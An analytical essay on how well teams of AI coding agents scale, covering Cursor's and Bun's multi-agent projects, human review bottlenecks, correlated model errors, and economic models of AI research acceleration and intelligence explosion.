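Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, had less success with agents of equal status. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes a design in which agents claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

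Karp and Flatt's formula then gives an apparent serial fraction of 0.30 to 0.47. Amdahl's law limits the speedup for those values to between 2.1 and 3.4, so adding more agents to this design would have made it almost no faster. The fraction is only as reliable as Lin's informal figure for throughput. It also measures the design rather than the work, since the agents spent most of their time waiting for the lock. The compiler team's locks probably caused less waiting because each task had its own file, so an agent that held one lock did not block the other fifteen.

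Cursor then removed the locks. An agent could read the shared file at any time, but its changes failed if another agent had changed the file since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but with nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They could work for long periods without moving the project forward.

Cursor's next design gave agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and completed it without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the project should continue. This solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of workers change the same code with few conflicts. Like Brooks's surgical team, the design avoids most of the pairwise communication in his formula.

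Lin and his colleagues also tried an integrator, an agent that checked the workers' results and resolved conflicts. They removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Kim and colleagues had found that teams with a coordinator made fewer errors, but those teams were small. When hundreds of workers need the same checker, they have to queue.

The agents' main project was a web browser, which they wrote in about a week. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as writing that it "kind of works". Lin does not report the browser's cost or any measurements of what it can do. In another experiment, agents spent more than three weeks converting Cursor's own interface to a different framework. Their version passed early automatic checks but still needed careful review. In a third experiment, according to Lin,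 a single long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster. Cursor had already accepted that code for an upcoming product.

### Translating Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes in Bun. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

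Sumner supervised the project alone. He ran about 50 workflows, programs that repeatedly assign agents to write, review and correct code. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Agents also listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files.

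About two minutes into the full run, agents began to interfere with each other. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded every unsaved change in it, including other agents' work. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, with one copy per group.

Much of the team's work was checking. To fix compilation errors, the 64 agents formed 16 teams of four. One agent wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it, and the fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Only a quarter of the agents wrote initial fixes, so the 64 agents did not produce 64 times as much new code as one agent would.

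The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and that none of it worked. Writing it twice as fast would have saved only one of the project's 11 days. Agents then had to fix about 16,000 compilation errors, which they divided up by file, before working through the failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, but the last 23 took another day and a half on Linux alone, so progress slowed from about 475 files a day to about 15. The last failures were probably the hardest, and with so few left, extra agents had little to do.

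The agents also shared a computer. One slow search command could freeze its disk for minutes, and the computer crashed several times. Amdahl had expected a similar loss when processors share memory.

Sumner reports that the translation passed all of Bun's existing tests and introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5 percent faster in his benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. The evidence of quality is much better here than for the compiler or the browser, because many people now depend on the translated code.

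### No single agent for comparison

| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of code | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | 2.1 billion | just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | hundreds | about 1 week | over 1 million | trillions | not published |
| Bun | 64 at peak | 11 days | about 1 million | 79 billion | about $165,000 |

None of the developers gave the same project to a single agent, so nobody knows how much time the extra agents saved. The compiler took 16 agents two weeks, or 32 agent-weeks. If one agent would have needed 32 weeks, the speedup was 16. But the published figures are also consistent with one agent finishing in eight weeks, which would make the speedup 4 and mean that three-quarters of the agents' time was wasted.

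Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun. If so, the agents finished about 33 times sooner. That figure relies on his guess about the engineers. It also doesn't show how much using more than one agent helped, because a single agent might have been much faster than three engineers too.

The compiler cost about 20 cents per line and Bun about 16 cents, so the cost per line was no higher for the larger team. But the two teams used different models, and translating existing code is easier than writing a compiler, so the figures can't show whether coordination cost more with 64 agents than with 16.

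These accounts are probably too favorable. Carlini and Sumner work for the company that sells Claude, Lin's company sells coding agents, and developers have little reason to publicize a project that failed. Their descriptions of setbacks are more credible, since admitting that twenty agents did the work of two or three is unlikely to help sales. The setbacks also resemble those that Mieczkowski and colleagues observed in teams of up to five agents, which claimed the same tasks and overwrote each other's files.

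All three teams were also reproducing a kind of program that already existed. The compiler's developers had test suites and GCC to compare it with. The Bun team had the original code and tests that made more than a million checks. A list of failing tests already divides the work, because an agent can take any test on it and find out immediately whether a fix worked. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

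Someone designing a new product first has to decide what it should do. Brooks regretted giving 150 people this job for OS/360. In these projects, earlier programmers had already made most of these decisions.

### The dispute over dividing a project

Before these projects, two companies had given developers conflicting advice. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in a post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that every action an agent takes involves small decisions that agents working in parallel can't see. For example, one agent may choose a visual style for a game's background while another draws a character in a different style, so the parts don't fit together even though each is fine on its own. Cognition recommended using a single agent that works through the steps in order and remembers all of them.

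That same week, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends several others to search for information simultaneously and then combines their findings. The two companies disagreed less than this suggests, because agents that only look things up can't spoil each other's work, and Anthropic also thought that less of the work in most programming could be done in parallel than in research.

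Anthropic has since used parallel agents for large-scale programming. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* reports that individual developers translated ten code packages in a month, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long. These projects were also translations, so they don't show that a team of agents can divide up the design of something new.

Cognition's objection correctly predicts some of the trouble in the larger projects, such as agents rewriting functions that the C compiler already had. But Bun's agents did not need to see each other's reasoning to produce compatible code, because the written guide and the original program had already settled most of the small decisions. Parallel work is therefore safer when someone can make the shared decisions before the agents start. When those decisions come up only during the work, a single agent has the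 advantage that Cognition claimed.

### When people review the code

At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read the million lines that Bun's agents added. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on tests and on agents reviewing each other's work. Many firms instead have a colleague review each pull request, a set of changes proposed for the shared code.

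Review must follow writing, so a change always takes at least as long as its review, however fast it is written. Across a firm, though, different people can review different changes at once, so review is not serial in Amdahl's sense. Review limits throughput as the editor shared by ten writers does. Once reviewers are fully occupied, faster writing only lengthens the queue, unless the firm finds more reviewers or reviews less thoroughly.

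He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per person within a year by using AI. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

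Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase reflects all the changes at the company, not only AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, but the researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

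The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that people produced more code, although He and colleagues could not measure how much the code accomplished.

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

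| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the number of pull requests gives a rough idea of how much reviewing people did. The number of pull requests that received a written comment from a reviewer rose about 1.7-fold, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the increase in output depended on the company accepting less human review. If it had required written comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they did, output could have risen only 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

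Changes that received thorough human review took longer than before. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20 percent longer than others from first human review to completion, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

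The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise after the company reduced human review. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that share would not reflect faults that users had not yet found or code that will be hard to maintain. Human review was a bottleneck that the company could bypass, but the harm from doing so may take years to appear.

Open-source AI projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators",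 the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents came into use.

### More commits than releases

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and delivering a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

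| Measure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases, which are numbered versions of a program ready for use. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and launching products.

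Amdahl's formula can illustrate how this might happen, with the 2.8-fold gain in commits in place of the number of workers. If writing code is the part that sped up, an overall speedup of 1.3 implies that it used to take (1 − 1/1.3)/(1 − 1/2.8), or about 36 percent, of the time needed for a release. Even if AI reduced that time to zero, developers could complete releases only 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as fast as before.

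However, Amdahl's formula describes the time needed for a fixed task, whereas Demirer and colleagues counted what developers produced, so the result isn't an estimate of how developers spend their time. Developers may make more commits because each is smaller, or start projects that never reach a release, and a release may contain more than it used to. The result also depends heavily on which count is used as a proxy for the speed of writing code. Using lines of code instead of commits gives a share of 24 percent and a maximum speedup of 1.32, while using pull requests gives 38 percent and 1.63.

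Demirer and colleagues fitted a more general model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other (zero means not at all). Amdahl's formula is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.25 and human effort held constant, a single stage in which the AI-assisted input has a weight of 0.36 could never produce more than 0.64^(−1/3), or 1.16, times its original output. The limit for the whole process can be higher, because agents also help with later stages.

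Even released software is only an intermediate result if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them; the data don't show which.

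## Arguments that copies of an AI escape the limits on human teams

Brooks argued that adding people can delay a project mainly because newcomers have to learn it and everyone then has more colleagues to talk to. Some writers on AI argue that these problems are specific to human workers, and that a company able to copy its workers would mostly avoid them.

### The case for copying

The economist Robin Hanson worked out a detailed version of this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines computer emulations of human brains, which he calls ems. An employer trains one em for a job and then makes many copies, each with the same memories and habits, so training costs little per worker. Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. They start at the beginning of a workday and retire or end before it is over. Employers also copy whole teams, whose members already know how to work together.

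Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes a similar argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He writes about future successors to language models that can do almost anything a person can. He imagines Google running a million copies of its best engineers, with all their judgement and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). Copies of the chief executive could replace every middle manager and review every change to the code. Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

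If these arguments are right, a copy, unlike Brooks's newcomer, starts with the original's skills and can also start with its context, meaning the conversation and files the original was working from. No colleague has to stop work to teach it. A manager can create a copy when there is work to do and stop it when there isn't, whereas someone hired for a late project usually stays on the payroll afterwards.

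### Staffing a late project with copies

In the earlier staffing model, six people each finished one unit of work a week, and three newcomers needed three weeks of training. Without the training, all nine people work at 90 percent efficiency from the first day and finish 8.1 units a week. The table compares how many weeks the work takes.

| Units left | Six alone | Three human newcomers join | Three copies join |
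|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |

The copies cut the remaining time by 26 percent no matter how late they are added. Because the team loses no time to training, it benefits immediately, so Brooks's law does not hold at any stage of this project.

Copies still raise total labor, from 24 to about 27 worker-weeks when 24 units of work are left, because everyone loses a tenth of their time to coordination. Like human newcomers, the copies help only if efficiency stays above two-thirds. A manager who notices the problem can stop the three copies the same day, so overstaffing with AI does less harm than overhiring.

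### How the cost of learning comes back

A new copy of a model has the model's general skills but, unlike a veteran team member, has no information about the project until it reads about it. A developer can instead duplicate an agent in the middle of a task, including its conversation, but the duplicate has only the information that agent had. If six agents have each built a different part, a copy of one is not an expert on the other five parts.

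A newcomer delays this project only by taking up other workers' time, so reading alone can't delay it. If the three copies need half a week to read and disturb nobody, the original six finish 3 units in the meantime and all nine finish the other 21 in 2.6 weeks. The total is 3.1 weeks, still well under 4. If fewer than 3 units had been left, the six would have finished before the copies were ready, and adding the copies would not have changed the finish date.

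Copies can take up that time by making mistakes that others have to repair. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so on a large project a copy has to work from a summary or a selection of files. If a summary omits a random 5 percent of the project's design decisions, the chance that it includes all 20 decisions a task depends on is only 36 percent. The copy could look up a missing decision in the original files, but it may have no sign that anything is missing.

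If each faulty unit of work is useless and takes another worker as long to remove as it took to write, the three copies add nothing when about 39 percent of their work is faulty. Above that rate they delay the project, and Brooks's law holds again even though nobody spent time on teaching. Real agents may have a much lower fault rate, especially where tests catch mistakes early.

The project also changes while the copies read it. In half a week, the six veterans write 3 more units, some of which may contradict what the copies have just learned. Human newcomers have this problem too, but a company that can add a thousand copies at once could make the project change much faster.

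### Communication between copies

Patel expects future copies to exchange latent representations, the internal numbers a neural network computes, instead of words. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He also mentions that something like words might still be useful, because compressing a thought into a message could force a model to work out what matters.

Copies of current AI models still misunderstand each other. In timing experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, every team consisted of instances of a single model, and the teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than one agent.

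Even perfect messages take time to read. Suppose every agent has to read everything the others write, and writing a page takes an agent 100 times as long as reading one. Let x be the share of time each of N agents spends writing. An agent then spends x(N − 1)/100 of its time reading the others' work. The two shares add up to 1, so x = 1/(1 + (N − 1)/100), and the team writes

N/(1 + 0.01(N − 1))

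times as much as one agent. This is Amdahl's formula with a serial fraction of 0.01, although none of the work is serial. Sixteen agents write about 14 times as much as one, a thousand write 91 times as much, and no team can reach 100 times.

Unlike Gunther's law, this formula has no peak. Adding a copy always raises output, but eventually by very little. The formulas differ because Gunther's pairwise term adds a fixed amount of time for each colleague, whereas here agents who spend more time reading also write less for others to read.

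AI has an advantage in this model because language models read much faster than they write. A transformer can process the tokens of an existing text together but produces new ones in sequence. A team of people who read only ten times as fast as they write would have a ceiling of ten. Copying an AI doesn't raise the ceiling, though, because it doesn't change the ratio of reading speed to writing speed. Dividing the project so that each agent needs to read only a tenth of the others' work would raise the ceiling from 100 to 1,000, but the same reorganization would help people too.

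### Merging their work

Copies trained in the same way tend to write in the same style, which should make their work easier to combine, but they may also tend to choose the same task. If 16 agents each pick one of 1,000 files at random, there are 120 pairs of agents, and an average of 0.12 pairs per round will clash by picking the same file. With 160 agents, there are 12,720 pairs and an average of about 13 clashes. If the agents all pick from the same 100 files, both averages are ten times as high. Assigning the files in advance prevents these clashes, whether the workers are people or copies.

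Patel uses "merge" in a more ambitious sense, in which a central model would send out specialized copies and then absorb what each had learned through summaries, latent representations or direct changes to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This would be a great advantage over human firms, where much of what an employee knows leaves with the employee. But even with pooled knowledge, if two copies have built incompatible designs, someone must still choose one, and the work that depends on the choice has to wait.

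### The critical path

Copying an AI does not shorten the critical path. If the path is a chain of ten steps that each take an instance one day, it takes ten days whether there is one instance or a million. Extra copies can prepare for several possible results in advance, as in the example of building two designs before the committee chooses, but this saves time by changing the plan so that the chain is shorter.

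A faster instance does shorten the chain. One that runs ten times as fast finishes the ten steps in one day instead of ten, if it does all the work itself. If four of the ten days go to waiting for a laboratory test or a customer's reply, the faster instance needs 4.6 days, and no increase in speed can bring the total below four.

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed. If 5 percent of a task is serial, the 1,000 ems can finish it at most 20 times faster than one human-speed em could, while the single fast em can finish it 1,000 times faster if it doesn't have to wait for anything external. Hanson therefore expects managers and programmers to run fast, and suggests that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lives building one software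 system. For language models, the cost of running an instance may rise more than proportionally with its speed. If speed costs much more than copies, companies will run many copies even for work that one fast instance would do better.

### Shared blind spots

Copies of an AI are also more likely than separately hired people to make the same mistakes. Suppose sixteen copies estimate how long a project will take, and all of them forget to allow for testing. Averaging their estimates reduces the errors that differ from copy to copy, but the average still leaves out the time for testing. Sixteen people with different experience would be more likely to include someone who had seen testing delay an earlier project.

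To measure the effect, let each estimate's error have variance σ², the average squared size of the error when estimates are right on average. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of N errors has a variance of Nσ² plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

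As N grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, but the variance never falls below ρσ². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to agents' votes and finds the same lower limit.

The part in brackets is Amdahl's formula for a team's time, with ρ in place of the serial fraction. N correlated estimates are therefore equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.36, a thousand copies are equivalent to fewer than three independent estimates, and the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls only to about 60 percent of a single copy's.

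### How alike language models are

Researchers have measured these correlations mostly among different models, which are presumably less alike than copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

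Some of this agreement may come from the test. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. Such questions would make up a larger share of better models' errors, which could help explain why those models seem more alike.

Other studies convert the correlations into a number of independent votes. Most concern judges, which are models that grade or compare answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on the relations between sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on choosing the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software. The last column gives the 1/ρ limit for each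 study's results.

| Study | Voters | Worth in independent votes | Limit with unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2–2.5 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Two of these studies also compared closely related models with more distant ones. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which implies limits of about 1.9 and 2.9 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. But that study did not find that model family alone explained the shared errors, so using models from several companies does not guarantee independent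 errors.

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) infers a lower correlation, at most about 0.06, in its own experiment. The paper's published formula and figures give about 0.09, but even at that correlation a large group would be worth up to 11 independent agents.

Voting can still help when the copies' errors are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the accuracy of a vote among many samples from one model approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 80 questions correctly. On each of another 20, it has a 30 percent chance of being right and a 50 percent chance of giving the same wrong answer. A single copy scores 54 percent on average across the 100 questions, and a very large vote scores 80 percent. The first few dozen copies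 help a great deal, but the last 20 questions stay wrong however many copies vote.

### Copies compared with people

People share blind spots too, especially if they went to the same schools or work for the same firm. The case against copies therefore depends on whether people are less alike than copies, and there is less evidence on this. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

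Researchers dispute how strong this effect is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. If every model had its own way of answering, the 50 most similar responses to a request would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper used responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, which makes any answers to the same request look alike. They found that some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

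Developers can make copies less alike. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that a model judged proofs more accurately with 12 different prompts, each directing it to a different aspect of a proof, than with the best single prompt repeated 12 times. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and personas did better than 16 identical ones. Including a stronger model could explain part of that result, but giving copies of one model different personas also helped. Hanson expects employers of ems to also want teams whose members have different information and styles of thinking.

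Shared blind spots matter most when copies check each other. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults, two independent reviewers both miss 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12 percent. Running the program or checking a proof in Lean avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Copies that divide up a project can repeat the same misunderstanding in every part of it, though their similarity doesn't slow the work.

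### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three forms that an intelligence far beyond the human level could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they have.

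Running more copies of an AI raises their total throughput, but each copy works no faster than the original and has the same abilities. This doesn't necessarily create a collective superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition must perform vastly better than anything that exists now. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, corporations resemble collective superintelligence more than speed or quality superintelligence, but fall well short of it. They can do far more than any one person if they can divide the work into many human-sized pieces to be done in parallel.

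The reading guide argues that a single mind, if fast enough, can do anything a comparable group can, because it doesn't have to divide the task or communicate. For example, someone who works ten times as fast can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately may find it only a little sooner than one. The guide offers one possible exception, that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. This exception is even weaker for a group of copies, because they start with the same knowledge.

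Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large group of copies could gain speed by designing faster chips, or quality by training a more capable model, but only as quickly as their research allowed.

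## Economic models of research by many AI copies

Economists have long had formulas for how technological progress depends on the number of researchers. AI forecasters now use them to estimate how much thousands of AI copies would speed up progress.

### Duplicated effort

In a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, N researchers count as N^λ. The parallelization exponent, λ, is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the model as

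rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β),

where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as technology advances.

With λ = 0.5, a thousand copies count as about 32 researchers, and with λ = 0.7 as about 126. Output per copy falls as the number of copies grows, but total output has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's formula. Each tenfold increase in copies multiplies progress by 3.2 if λ is 0.5 and by 5 if it is 0.7.

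In this model, making researchers ten times as fast speeds up progress more than having ten times as many of them. If every researcher works ten times as fast and never has to wait for anything else, they do ten months of research in one month, with no more duplication than before. To get the same gain from extra copies, a company would need 100 times as many copies if λ is 0.5, or about 27 times as many if it is 0.7.

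The formula is a convenient approximation. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will almost always pick ten different ideas, so λ is close to 1. A thousand researchers cover about 632 ideas, and ten thousand cover nearly all of them. The last tenfold increase therefore raises progress by only 58 percent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.2. A value of λ that fits a few hundred researchers may be far too high for a million copies, unless the copies can also come up with more ideas.

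### Why λ is hard to estimate

When technology improves at a steady percentage rate, comparing its growth with the growth in the number of researchers gives only the ratio λ/β, often written r, and not λ itself. For example, if researchers and technology both triple every year, r is 1, whether λ and β are both 0.3 or both 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues use roughly these figures for AI. They cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, needing a third of the computing power to reach the same capabilities, and that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. Other estimates of r are higher. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*,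 Ho and Whitfill caution that the debate's data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realize.

The two pairs of values fit the past equally well but give different forecasts if a company suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers. With λ and β at 0.3, progress is at first 8 times as fast. With both at 0.9, it is at first 500 times as fast, but the easy improvements run out much sooner. After a year, the company has made about 3.9 years of progress at the old pace with the lower values and 6.3 years with the higher ones. The value of λ therefore affects the forecast much more in the first weeks than over the whole year.

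Values such as 0.5 and 0.7 are illustrative and don't come from measurements of AI research. The open-source records that Gote and colleagues studied imply an exponent of 0.66 to 0.80 for total output, but writing code is different from making discoveries. λ could be lower for copies of an AI because they tend to have the same ideas, or higher because a program can assign each copy a different idea.

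Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same computing power.

### Waiting for experiments

Making researchers faster helps less when they have to wait for other things, such as experiments. If a fifth of a research cycle is spent waiting for experiments, faster researchers can make the cycle at most five times as fast. Extra copies don't shorten the wait either, but they can run other experiments in the meantime if they have the equipment.

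Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of AI instances, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They would still have to wait for cells to grow and for animals to respond to treatments, and they would often need the result of one experiment to design the next.

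Amodei nevertheless expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and he thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other. Scientists could also have made some of them much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that the delay came from a missing idea, which more or better researchers might have had sooner.

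Dario Amodei is very skeptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. His objection is therefore about latency, the time that one chain of experiments takes, and not about throughput, the average rate of progress.

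Amodei calls his figures guesses and expects the limits to loosen, for example if researchers learn to do in cell cultures what used to require live animals. Some commenters discussing his essay on LessWrong thought he still overestimated the limits. One suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. This is plausible for experiments slowed by human labor, but robots would not make cells grow faster.

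### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, although they don't have to wait for cells to grow, as some biologists do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. If the company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, many of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

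Forecasters disagree about whether this would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Both sides use a standard economic formula for the pace of progress Y, given computing power K and research labor L:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight α reflects the importance of computing power, and ρ measures how easily labor can replace it. If ρ is −1 and K stays at 1, the formula becomes 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), which is Amdahl's formula with α as the serial fraction. Any negative ρ implies a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster progress becomes with α = 0.5 and fixed computing power.

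| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

When ρ is 0, multiplying labor by a thousand gives the same gain as λ = 0.5 did, even though this formula ignores duplicated effort. A shortage of chips can therefore look like duplicated effort, which makes λ even harder to measure.

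Researchers at Epoch AI argued that computing power would probably be a bottleneck. As an example, they cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that with this value an acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. He objected that the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold in such data, whereas an AI company might multiply its research labor by thousands.

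The manufacturing data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best researcher at their company instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

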